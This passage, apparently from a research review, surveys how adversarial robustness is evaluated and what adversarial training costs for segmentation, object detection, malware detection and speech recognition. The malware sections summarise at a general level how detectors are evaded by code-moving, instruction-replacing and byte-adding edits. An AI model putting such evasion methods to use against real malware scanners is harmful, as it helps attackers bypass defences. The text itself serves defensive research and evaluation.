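The last column shows that the robust-backbone model fails to protect small objects. The usual mIoU pools all the pixels of a class over the test set, so large objects dominate it. Suppose one image contains a bird of 9,900 pixels and another a bird of 100, and an attack erases only the small one. The pooled score for birds is 0.99, but the average of the two images' scores is 0.5. Halmosi and colleagues averaged the scores of individual images, and the model's score fell from 43.5 on clean images to 7.5 under attack. In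 their pictures, the attacks erase small birds completely but leave most of a large one.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that none of the best-known models is significantly robust. That is too harsh on the robust-backbone models, which were trained with a bound of 4/255 but attacked here at 8/255. This model's pixel accuracy was almost the same under all ten attacks (70.6%) as in the earlier SEA test (71.0%), despite small differences in how the two teams resized the images. Its robustness on large regions is therefore real. Whether it is robust on small objects at 4/255 remains open, because this test used only the larger bound.

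Using ten attacks was worthwhile because different models fail against different ones. On Cityscapes, a DDC-AT model had an image-wise mIoU of 49.6 on clean images, 45.3 under one version of an attack called DAG, and 0.6 under another of the ten attacks. If tested only with that version of DAG, the model would have seemed almost fully robust.

### One changed setting in object detection

Detection has a similar problem with a simpler cause. Earlier studies of robust detectors tested them with FGSM, or with PGD whose step size α equalled the full bound ε. With ε = 8 and α = 8, a pixel that starts at its original value can only change by −8, 0 or +8, so the attack can't make the small corrections that are the point of using PGD. Li and colleagues tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found that ε/4 did the most damage.

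They then attacked AARD, a defence for the SSD detector with a component trained to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Its developers had reported an AP50 of 41.5 under an attack on the labels. Li and colleagues used the released code and model, kept ε at 8/255 and changed only the step size. AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The component that spots adversarial images worked only for large changes, and several small steps got past it.

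Two other defences, MTD and CWAT, held up better. Both are forms of adversarial training with losses designed for detectors. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with each and also tested SSD versions. AP50 stayed between 18 and 21 under the attack on labels. Plain adversarial training did about as well, so the special losses add little, but the robustness of all three seems to be real. With a robust backbone and a better recipe, Faster R-CNN reached an AP50 of 31 to 32.

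These detection figures are less reliable than the best ones in segmentation. Li and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack because it is very slow on detectors and some of its attacks only make sense for classifiers. Their test runs PGD for 20 steps with each of three losses, while SEA runs 300 steps per loss. A detector's loss also adds up many separate predictions, so the attack may keep working on predictions that are already wrong instead of changing correct ones, as happens in segmentation. Stronger attacks would probably lower all the scores somewhat, but they are less likely to reverse the large gap between ordinary and robust backbones.

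Newer defences that don't rely on adversarial training also have testing problems. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) proposes flagging an image as suspicious when a detector and a segmentation model disagree about its contents. It reports near-perfect detection of 40-step PGD attacks on driving scenes. But each attack targeted only one of the two models, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool both in the same way.

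### Malware: the choice of attack matters more than its strength

For images, an attacker with full knowledge of the model is the worst case, because every attacker is allowed the same changes. This doesn't hold for malware, where an attack with no knowledge of the detector can outperform one with full knowledge because it has better program edits to choose from.

Bostani and colleagues designed Rubik, their study of Android malware, to reveal such differences. They trained models on two datasets of apps using feature-space attacks and, on one dataset, also the realistic attacks PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid. They then tested every model against both realistic attacks, starting from 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught. The study took more than 3,000 evaluations and over six months of computing.

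They also corrected for a common mistake. Some detectors resist an attack fairly well without adversarial training, so a high score afterwards doesn't show that the training helped. Rubik subtracts the score of the ordinary model, R_v, from that of the adversarially trained one, R_h. To compare settings, it then divides by the room that was left for improvement:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

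A detector that improves from 40% to 70% achieves 50% of the possible gain (30 of 60 points), while one that improves from 65% to 70% achieves only 14% (5 of 35 points).

Testing against one attack isn't enough to establish robustness. The deep network on DREBIN features gained 63.6% against PK-Greedy, the attack used to train it, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. A study that tested only against PK-Greedy would have reported a great success. Both attacks are realistic, so realism alone doesn't make a test adequate.

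The same kind of network did far better after training with JSMA, a feature-space attack, gaining 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. On the denser RAMDA features, training a deep network with EvadeDroid also protected it well against both attacks. The failure to generalise therefore depends on the features, the model and the training attack, and isn't a fixed property of malware detection. Finding it requires testing with an attack that the model didn't train on.

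Bostani and colleagues warn that retraining a model with the same bound can change its clean score. For large studies, they recommend fixing the random seed instead of repeating each run. Small differences between individual Rubik models may therefore be noise, but a 63-point gap is far too large for that.

Other malware studies also have weaknesses. Al-Dujaili and colleagues worked only with features, so their evasion rates may include programs that nobody could build. Lucas and colleagues edited real Windows programs, which is much better. But Bostani and colleagues point out that a scanner might discard bytes that an attacker adds to parts of the file that never run. An attack that adds such bytes could therefore fail in practice even though the malware still works.

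### Speech: how many steps are enough

Attacks on speech recognisers can need many more steps than attacks on image classifiers, especially when the attacker wants a particular phrase. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, trained recognisers on several tasks at once, without adversarial training, and attacked them with PGD. They measured the word error rate against the attacker's phrase, so a higher rate means a less successful attack. Increasing the attack from 500 to 2,000 steps lowered the rate from 101% to 66% for their most resistant model, which had looked completely safe at 500 steps. For a simpler recogniser with only a CTC output, the rate fell from 38% to 7%.

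Few adversarially trained recognisers have been tested nearly this hard. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* has the most demanding test, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its defences, and tries to make it output a chosen phrase. One version of the defence fine-tunes an ordinary recogniser on 7-step PGD attacks with bounds between 0.0001 and 0.02. Another puts a denoiser, a network that cleans the sound, in front of the recogniser and fine-tunes only the denoiser. The table gives word error rates at a bound of 0.01, over 100 recorded sentences. All three systems in the table also add a little random noise to the input, a defence known as randomised smoothing.

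| System | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps | PGD, 500 steps, against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 13.1 | 65.7 | 101.4 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 20.5 | 40.4 | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuned denoiser | 9.7 | 10.3 | 25.4 | 100.1 |

Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last. FGSM is close to useless as a test here, because it makes the undefended system look safe and the fine-tuned recogniser look worse than no defence, while 500 steps of PGD show the opposite. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but the recogniser still gets about two words in three wrong under the longest attack, up from one in twenty on clean speech. The last column seems more reassuring, since the attacker hardly ever gets the phrase, but Das and Chau's results are a reason for doubt. Their models also looked safe at 500 steps, although Das and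 Chau used a different norm and much smaller steps relative to the bound.

Huq and colleagues tested speech recognisers against untargeted PGD attacks of up to 100 steps. The word error rate of their PGD-trained recogniser was 39.6% after 20 steps and 41.0% after 100. For an FGSM-trained one it was 40.3% and 40.5%. This stability is some evidence that the robustness is real. Attacks transferred from a different recogniser also did less damage than direct ones, as one would expect if the gradients are reliable for finding attacks.

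However, these experiments used a tiny perturbation bound of 0.00004. Even the undefended recogniser's error rate only rose from 28.8% on clean speech to 75.6% after 100 attack steps, whereas undefended image models usually lose all their accuracy. The attack also appears to change the spectrogram directly, and the altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. The results therefore only support a claim about robustness to small changes in the model's input features.

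The evidence for other speech models is thinner. Huq and colleagues note that *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, which used FGSM training to cope with noise, didn't report results under diverse attacks. Resistance to noise is a weak guide to resistance to an attacker. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) attacked recognisers trained with background noise, echoes and changes of speed. Noise training helped some models a little, but attacks of up to 3,000 steps still made the recognisers output the attacker's chosen phrase in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

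Speaker-recognition models have been tested better than many speech recognisers. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), 100 steps of PGD cut an undefended system's accuracy to 0%, while one trained with 10-step PGD resisted the attack. But the trained system did poorly against a Carlini attack, which limits the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the largest change to any sample. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that PGD training with a bound of 0.001 protected only up to that bound. Larger bounds protected more but reduced ordinary performance unacceptably, and above 0.01 the training failed to converge.

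Speech also has no single attack that reliably measures every model's robustness. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran a range of attacks on many architectures and found that the ranking of the attacks changed considerably between architectures. A recogniser that withstands the attack that worked best on another model may therefore still be vulnerable to a different one.

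### Which results can support a comparison

The table sorts the main results by how reliable they are for comparison with image classifiers. The last column is a judgement based on the tests above.

| Models | Hardest test | What survives | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, half-clean batches (including DDC-AT) | Ten attacks at 8/255 | About 0% of pixels | None as robust models |
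| Segmentation, robust backbone | SEA and the ten attacks | About 71% of pixels at 8/255, few small objects | Strong for pixel accuracy, weak for small objects |
| Detection, AARD | 20-step PGD, small steps | AP50 of 0.7 | None |
| Detection, MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training | 20-step PGD with three losses | AP50 of 18 to 21 under the label attack, 31 to 32 with a robust backbone | Good for large differences; the scores are upper bounds |
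| Android malware, Rubik | Two realistic attacks | Anything from almost nothing to over 60%, depending on the pairing | Good if one names both the training attack and the test attack |
| Speech, fine-tuned on 7-step PGD | 500-step PGD against the whole system | About a third of words at a bound of 0.01 | Moderate; 100 sentences, perhaps too few steps |
| Speech, trained on spectrograms | 100-step PGD | About 60% of words at a bound of 0.00004 | Only for very small changes |

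## What adversarial training costs in each task

Adversarial training takes extra computation in all four tasks because it has to search for harmful inputs, but the amount varies greatly. A robust object detector can take about as much computation to train as an ordinary one if someone else has already trained its backbone. A robust malware detector that reads raw bytes can take most of a year of computing time. The number of attack steps accounts for most of the extra computation with images and probably with speech, but much less with malware.

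### The k + 1 rule

An ordinary training update has two parts. A forward pass runs the inputs through the model and computes the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to find how each weight affects that loss. One step of PGD needs the same pair of passes, except that the backward pass continues all the way to the pixels. An attack of k steps therefore takes k pairs, one after another, since each step starts from the image that the previous step produced. One more pair then updates the weights:

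$$\frac{\text{cost of an adversarial update}}{\text{cost of an ordinary update}} \approx k + 1$$

With k attack steps, each update takes about k + 1 times as much compute, which is about 11 times for ten-step PGD and twice for FGSM. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives the same rule and gives it as a lower bound for a whole training run. The total may be higher because a robust model may need more updates. Some researchers, including Wong and colleagues, leave out the weight update and count the slowdown as k.

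The rule measures computation, which isn't always proportional to training time. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports training times for CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. On two GPUs, training with a seven-step attack took about seven times as long as ordinary training, and training with a one-step attack took about twice as long. On eight GPUs, the seven-step version took about twice as long as ordinary training, and the one-step version took about the same time. Presumably, much of an ordinary run on eight GPUs is spent on something other than computing gradients, such as loading images.

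Total training time can also fall substantially without any change in the multiplier, because some techniques speed up ordinary training too. Mądry and colleagues needed 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours, to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven-step PGD. Wong and colleagues did it in 69 minutes by using a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. Under the same conditions, FGSM with a random starting point took 12 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 44%, compared with 51% for PGD.

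### Reusing gradients

PGD wastes some of its work. A backward pass goes through every layer on its way to the pixels, so it can produce the gradients for the weights at little extra cost. PGD uses only the pixel gradients during the attack and only the weight gradients afterwards. Free adversarial training uses both every time:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
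3. Update the weights and the perturbation, and clip the perturbation to the bound.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m turns, then move on to the next batch and keep the perturbation as the starting point.

Because each batch is repeated m times, the number of passes through the dataset is cut by a factor of m. With m = 4, a 24-epoch schedule becomes six passes, and each batch is used four times per pass. This takes as many gradient computations as 24 ordinary epochs, while ten-step PGD over 24 epochs takes 11 times as many.

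Free training differs from PGD training because the weights change after every step, so each perturbation targets a slightly older version of the model. The model also trains on the same images m times in a row. A larger m gives a stronger attack but fewer passes through the data. Li and colleagues tested this trade-off on Faster R-CNN detectors with a robust backbone. Under an attack on the labels, AP50 was 25.7 with m = 2, 32.2 with m = 4 and 31.1 with m = 6. Ten-step PGD scored 32.4, only 0.2 points above the best free-training result. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free training for all its adversarially trained models.

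*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) also reuses gradients, but to set the size of the attack step. Like FGSM, it takes a single attack step per update. It extends the backward pass of the weight update by one layer, to the pixels, and compares the resulting gradient with the one from the attack. The comparison shows how sharply the loss surface bends, and the method uses this to set the step size for the next batch with almost no extra computation.

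They also complain that many fast methods require a lot of hidden computation for tuning. By the k + 1 rule, a single-step run takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs and a seven-step PGD run about as much as eight, so trying four settings of a single-step method cancels the saving. Teymourian and colleagues searched for settings that would make some older methods work on a set of medical images and found none. Even among image classifiers, a method that needs little computation on one dataset may need much more on another.

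### Segmentation and detection: more steps and longer schedules

The k + 1 rule applies unchanged to segmentation and detection because the attack works on pixels in the same way, but each pass takes more compute. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues trained on images of 473 by 473 pixels, about 4.5 times as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224 for ImageNet classifiers. Their models also need a decoder to label each pixel.

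Segmentation also needs more of these passes. With an ordinary backbone, two attack steps and 50 epochs were too few on PASCAL VOC, so Croce and colleagues had to use five steps or train for 300 epochs.

The table compares the training compute of the models, which all have the same architecture. Multiplying the number of epochs by k + 1 gives the equivalent number of ordinary epochs. The last column gives mIoU under attack at ε = 4/255.

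| Dataset | Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost in ordinary epochs | mIoU under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Adversarially trained | 2 | 50 | 150 | 60.8 |
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 59.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 59.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | Adversarially trained | 5 | 50 | 300 | 64.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 64.8 |
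| ADE20K | Adversarially trained | 5 | 32 | 192 | 13.7 |
| ADE20K | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 12.8 |

Croce and colleagues report that robust initialisation, or starting from an adversarially trained backbone, cuts training by a factor of up to six on PASCAL VOC and four on ADE20K. The sixfold figure is fair for the best models, which reach an mIoU of about 65 with compute equal to 300 ordinary epochs from a robust backbone or 1,800 from an ordinary one. It overstates the saving for models trained with less compute. An ordinary backbone trained for 50 epochs with five attack steps comes within two points of the robust-backbone model that uses the equivalent of 150 ordinary epochs, and takes only twice the compute.

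These figures also leave out the compute needed to train the robust backbone. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training on ImageNet mostly uses two or three attack steps, so it takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. Li's and Croce's teams mostly downloaded backbones that other researchers had trained, so they used almost no compute for this step.

By a rough calculation, training about 20 segmentation models from a robust ImageNet classifier saves as much compute as making the classifier robust added. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so two extra pairs of passes per image over 50 epochs come to 128 million pairs. The segmentation training set has 8,498 images, so cutting training from 300 epochs to 50 with a two-step attack saves about 6.4 million pairs per model. Because the segmentation images are larger, the number of models needed is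 closer to five. If many teams download a public classifier, their combined savings soon exceed the extra compute.

A team that wants an unusual backbone has to do the full adversarial training itself. Li and colleagues added layers to a standard design, so they had to train the new version adversarially on ImageNet before they could build detectors on it.

One detection paper's usual recipe combines a downloaded robust backbone with free training at m = 4, and takes about as long as training an ordinary detector. The paper reports that full PGD needs "20×" the training time for similar robustness, but that multiple is relative to a 12-epoch schedule. Free training used two such schedules, so PGD took about ten times as long.

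In detection, a robust backbone seems to do more than shorten training. Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to five times as long, but these still fell well short of detectors with robust backbones. In segmentation, longer training did close the gap between ordinary and robust backbones on PASCAL VOC. The two studies used different attacks, backbones and schedules, so the tasks themselves may not explain the different results.

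### Speech: longer inputs, similar multiplier

Cost figures for speech are scarce. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) claims that adversarial training raises time and cost, "particularly for ASR systems" (automatic speech recognition), but gives no timings. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* describes the added training time as an obstacle to using very large speaker-recognition networks.

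*TransferBreaker* (2026) gives the best numbers on training time. It proposes a defence for fine-tuned speech recognisers and compares it with standard adversarial fine-tuning. The table lists hours per epoch for two large pre-trained models.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Ratio | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | 0.42 | 2.91 | 6.9 | 5.20 |
| Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.1 | 1.80 |

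A ratio of seven matches the k + 1 rule for a six-step attack and is well within the range for image classifiers. Memory use rose only slightly, from 17.2 to 18.9 GB for Whisper and from 18.1 to 18.4 GB for Wav2Vec2.

The ratios are nearly the same for Whisper and Wav2Vec2, even though Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece and Wav2Vec2 predicts the characters for all the frames at once. When people use a recogniser like Whisper, it has to search for a good transcript, which takes time. Training needs no search, because the loss measures how well the model predicts each piece given the correct pieces before it, and that takes one pass. Long recordings add computation to every pass in both ordinary and adversarial training. Long inputs and decoding therefore seem to increase the total computation for speech without much changing the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training.

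The multiplier could become a problem if training had to use attacks as strong as the strongest ones used in testing. Attacks that force a chosen phrase can take 500 steps or more, and training against a 500-step attack would take about 501 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is probably why the joint fine-tuning defence in the previous section used seven-step attacks in training and 500-step attacks only in testing. The extra computation may also fail to produce a usable model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, adversarial training of a Kaldi recogniser worked at a bound of 0.002 but failed to converge as the bound approached 0.006.

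Free adversarial training should in principle work for speech, since an attacker can change sound in small continuous steps, just as they can change pixels. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of free and PGD training for speech like the one for detectors.

### Malware: every example must be a working program

Lucas and colleagues started with a normally trained MalConv detector, a network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. They continued training it on batches of four unaltered and four altered programs. They used their three attacks (replacing instructions, moving code and adding bytes) separately and together.

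The first two attacks go through a program function by function. At each function, the attack generates edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged and keeps those that move the network's representation of the bytes in a direction that raises the loss. One iteration is a full pass through the program.

The gradient in this procedure only helps to choose among edits, and using it adds very little time. Moving code or adding bytes with gradients took at most 12% to 20% longer than doing it at random. Replacing instructions was faster with gradients, at 132 seconds per program instead of 478. Nearly all the time goes into analysing and rewriting the code.

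In earlier work, the instruction-replacing attack had taken 4,424 seconds per program on average. One epoch has 55,000 batches with four altered programs each, so the attacks alone would have taken

$$4{,}424 \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 973 \text{ million seconds} \approx 31 \text{ years}$$

if they ran one after another. Lucas and colleagues reduced this in three ways. They capped the attacks at between one and ten iterations instead of 200, since the first few do most of the damage. They also removed unnecessary work from the code, which cut a five-iteration attack from 2,116 seconds to 132 for replacing instructions and from 233 to 63 for moving code. Finally, they spread the attacks over more than 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers.

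With parallel workers, an epoch took between one and ten days instead of several months, but the total amount of computing did not fall. At 132 seconds per attack, an epoch still takes about 29 million seconds, or 336 days, of computing time.

Adding iterations increases the attack time less than the k + 1 rule would suggest. The attack that moves code took 28 seconds with one iteration, 45 with three, 63 with five and 101 with ten, or about 20 seconds plus 8 seconds per iteration. Going from one iteration to ten makes the attack take 3.6 times as long, while under the k + 1 rule a training update would take 5.5 times as long.

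The attacks also require more computation as the detector becomes more robust. Early in training, many attacks fooled the detector within a few iterations and stopped. Later, they almost always ran to the iteration limit. PGD on images normally takes a fixed number of steps, so the computation per attack stays the same throughout training.

### Why gradient reuse fails for working programs

Free training changes an image by adding a small amount to each pixel, and the result is still an image. For a program, the network represents each byte as a list of numbers, and the gradient applies to those numbers. A small step usually leads to numbers that match no byte, and substituting the nearest real byte will probably make the program crash. Finding an edit that follows the gradient and keeps the program working requires the slow code analysis. Free training would save only the gradient computations,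 which take a small part of the total time.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues argued in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) that, for this reason, neither gradient reuse nor weaker attacks can speed up training. They are right about gradient reuse but go too far about weaker attacks, because capping the iterations weakens the attack and was one of the main savings in the 2023 study.

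### GreedyBlock: training on broken programs

The 2024 study saves time by not requiring its training examples to run as programs. This idea began with Greedy-training, a method from the 2023 study. It overwrites the most influential bytes in a file with the values that best fool the detector. The altered file no longer runs, so it can't be used in an attack, but it takes little time to make. Greedy-training gave only modest robustness and caused many more errors on ordinary files.

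GreedyBlock-training changes the method by grouping the altered bytes into one to five continuous blocks, which look more like the bytes that real attacks insert. It alters one file per batch instead of half the batch. During training, it also randomly switches off some of the network's inputs and internal units so that the detector can't rely on a few bytes.

The table compares the most robust detector from each method. Robustness is 100% minus the highest success rate among seven attacks, all of which produce working programs.

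| Training examples | Computing time (million seconds) | Robustness | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions replaced | 29.5 | 6% | 96% |
| Code moved | 10.1 | 29% | 93% |
| Bytes added at the end | 0.5 | 20% | 87% |
| All three attacks | 15.0 | 67% | 91% |
| Greedy (broken programs) | 0.2 | 21% | 76% |
| GreedyBlock (broken programs) | 0.9 | 83% | 96% |

Lucas and colleagues estimate an average reduction in computation of 91%. This average excludes the two older methods that needed the least computation, which were faster than GreedyBlock but much less robust. The estimates for the adversarially trained detectors include only the time spent making attacks, so if anything they understate the reduction.

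The title's "hours, not months" is optimistic for the best model, though, which took 929,000 seconds, or nearly 11 days, in a single process. That is about as long as the slowest epochs took with 140 workers, so the saving is in computing power and not necessarily in waiting time.

The figure also excludes the search for good settings. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock models, and attacking all of them took several months. They chose the best model using the same 100 malicious programs on which they report its results, so its robustness of 83% is probably slightly too high.

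Testing can now take longer than training. In the 2023 study, fully testing one detector took about 1.5 million seconds on average, longer than training the best GreedyBlock model. Lucas and colleagues therefore trained a simple model to predict robustness from measurements that need little computation, such as the size of the detector's gradients and its resistance to added bytes. Its predictions correlated with the measured results at 0.90 or above, and attacking only the most promising detectors saved 50% to 80% of the computation.

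### What sets the multiplier

In every task, adversarial training requires a search, which takes extra computation. The malware results suggest that the perturbation set determines how long each search step takes. Greedy-training is the best comparison for the 2023 attacks because it uses the same network and dataset and also alters half of each batch. It still uses gradients to look for harmful bytes, but it doesn't check that the program runs. It took 0.2 million seconds, while training with attacks that move code took 50 times as long and training with attacks that replace instructions took almost 150 times as long.

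The computation that adversarial training needs in malware detection therefore depends on the detector's input and the number of attack steps. When the detector reads a list of yes/no features, as in the work of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, an attack needs only gradients and rounding, and the k + 1 rule applies again. Their 50-step attack makes training on a malicious file take about 51 times as much computation. They left benign files unaltered, so with equal numbers of each the average would be about 26 times. This is high by the standards of image classifiers, but researchers can reduce it by using fewer steps. When the detector reads raw bytes, even a single iteration of moving code takes 28 seconds per program.

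## Clean accuracy in detection and segmentation

Image classifiers and object detectors both lose clean accuracy when they become robust. Segmentation seemed to be an exception for several years, mostly because the models that kept their accuracy were not robust. The best recent segmentation models are robust and lose very little clean accuracy on one dataset, but more on a harder one.

### How much image classifiers lose

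Papers on robust classifiers usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies the ordinary model's accuracy for all 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model of the same architecture, but no such figure existed for about half the models, so Bunzel used a closely related architecture for those. The table gives the mean gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, with and without these substitutes. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the ℓ2 norm limits the total size of the change to an image.

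| Dataset and bound | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy, % | Gap, including substitutes | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, max norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, max norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | −17.5 | −14.0 |

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 is the least reliable, since only 10 of those 38 models have an exact match. Bunzel may have underestimated the ImageNet gap by using reference models trained with an older recipe when better models were available. Only two of the 186 models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

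Among robust models, however, the most robust also tend to have higher clean accuracy, though they still trail ordinary models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the max norm average 93.7% on clean images, six points above the average for all 98. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100 (74.9% against 66.6%) and ImageNet (77.9% against 73.1%).

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They built an artificial problem with two kinds of feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

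$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature x₁ usually matches the correct label and is hard to change. Each of the d weak features is mostly noise, with a small shift of η towards the correct label.

Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and there are 900 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of the weak features' average is correct 99.9% of the time, because that average is centred on ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 1/30.

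If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.2, the strong feature drops from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign, so the first classifier still scores 95%. But the attacker can shift every weak feature from a lean of +0.1 to a lean of −0.1, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) if the attacker's bound is at least 2η. In the example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can make them contradict it every time.

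This limit comes from the data and the perturbation set, not from how the classifier was trained. More data would therefore not help, and any other method of achieving robustness would reduce clean accuracy just as much. The limit disappears if the bound is small enough. With a bound of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the averaging classifier would still be right 99.2% of the time under attack.

Accuracy and robustness may not inherently conflict for photographs. People recognise an image just as well after every pixel has changed by 8/255, so some way of classifying photographs is both accurate and robust. The gap in clean accuracy would then reflect what networks can learn from limited data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work in which extra unlabelled images improved the trade-off, which fits this explanation. It also cites the finding of Ilyas and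 colleagues that ordinary classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but change under small perturbations, which fits Tsipras's view that accuracy and robustness conflict. The two views could both be true if the conflict exists for the features that networks learn easily but not for the ones people use.

### Object detection: the loss halves but stays

In the most informative detection experiments, Li and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the clean AP50 of their Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 80.4 to 58.5. With a robust backbone and an adjusted recipe, clean AP50 fell only to 69.7. These changes also improved robustness, raising AP50 under the attack on labels from 19.0 to 32.2.

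They also changed each part of the recipe separately. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is an alternative to AdamW. All the models in the table are adversarially trained.

| Backbone at the start | Update rule | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | AP50 under label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
| Taken from an ordinary detector | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
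| Robust ImageNet classifier | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust ImageNet classifier | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Same, trained twice as long | AdamW | One tenth | 70.1 | 31.2 |

The robust backbone alone accounts for 6.2 of the 11.2 recovered points, and the gentler learning rate and new update rule account for the other 5.0. The usual baseline of 58.5 already benefited from a backbone taken from a detector trained on clean images. Starting from an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave 44.6. The reported loss for the same detector, dataset and bound could therefore range from 10 to 36 points, depending on the starting backbone and training method.

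About ten points of the loss remain after all these changes, and doubling the training time recovers only 0.4 points. The simpler SSD detector benefited much less. Ordinary adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 76.2 to 54.8, and the new recipe raised it only to 58.2.

More data did not remove the loss of clean accuracy either. Li and colleagues used half the bound (4/255) on MS-COCO, which has seven times as many training images. They tested three quite different detectors, including FCOS, which predicts boxes in a single stage, and DN-DETR, which is based on a transformer. The table gives clean AP50.

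| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | Adversarial, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 35.6 | 46.6 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

With a robust backbone, all three detectors lose 13 or 14 points of AP50, about a fifth of their score or slightly more. Losses are larger on stricter measures. Faster R-CNN loses 21% of its score when a box must overlap the true one by 50%, as in AP50, and 28% when the overlap must be 75%, so the boxes that still meet the 50% threshold are also less precise. Losses are largest on small objects: on a stricter average over ten overlap thresholds, Faster R-CNN loses 38% of its score on small objects and 23% on large ones, and the other two detectors show the same pattern.

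One detector in these tests, AARD, kept its clean accuracy. It scored 75.4, less than a point below an ordinary SSD, but its AP50 under attack was 0.7. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that all adversarial training schemes for detectors lowered accuracy, and that AARD, which it calls RobustDet, scored higher than two such schemes on both clean and attacked images. The comparison is misleading because those two schemes gave up clean accuracy for some robustness, while AARD has none.

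### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not produced a robust detector that keeps its full clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC, but it has found more factors that affect how much accuracy is lost. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) trained SSD detectors against ℓ2 attacks. An ordinary SSD scored 78.7 on clean VOC images. An adversarially trained SSD scored 46.6 with an earlier recipe that used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each training batch. A version without batch normalisation scored 64.1 and was also more robust (16.8 against 7.5 under the attack on labels). The two versions also seem to have used different update rules, so batch normalisation may not account for the whole 17.5-point difference in clean scores.

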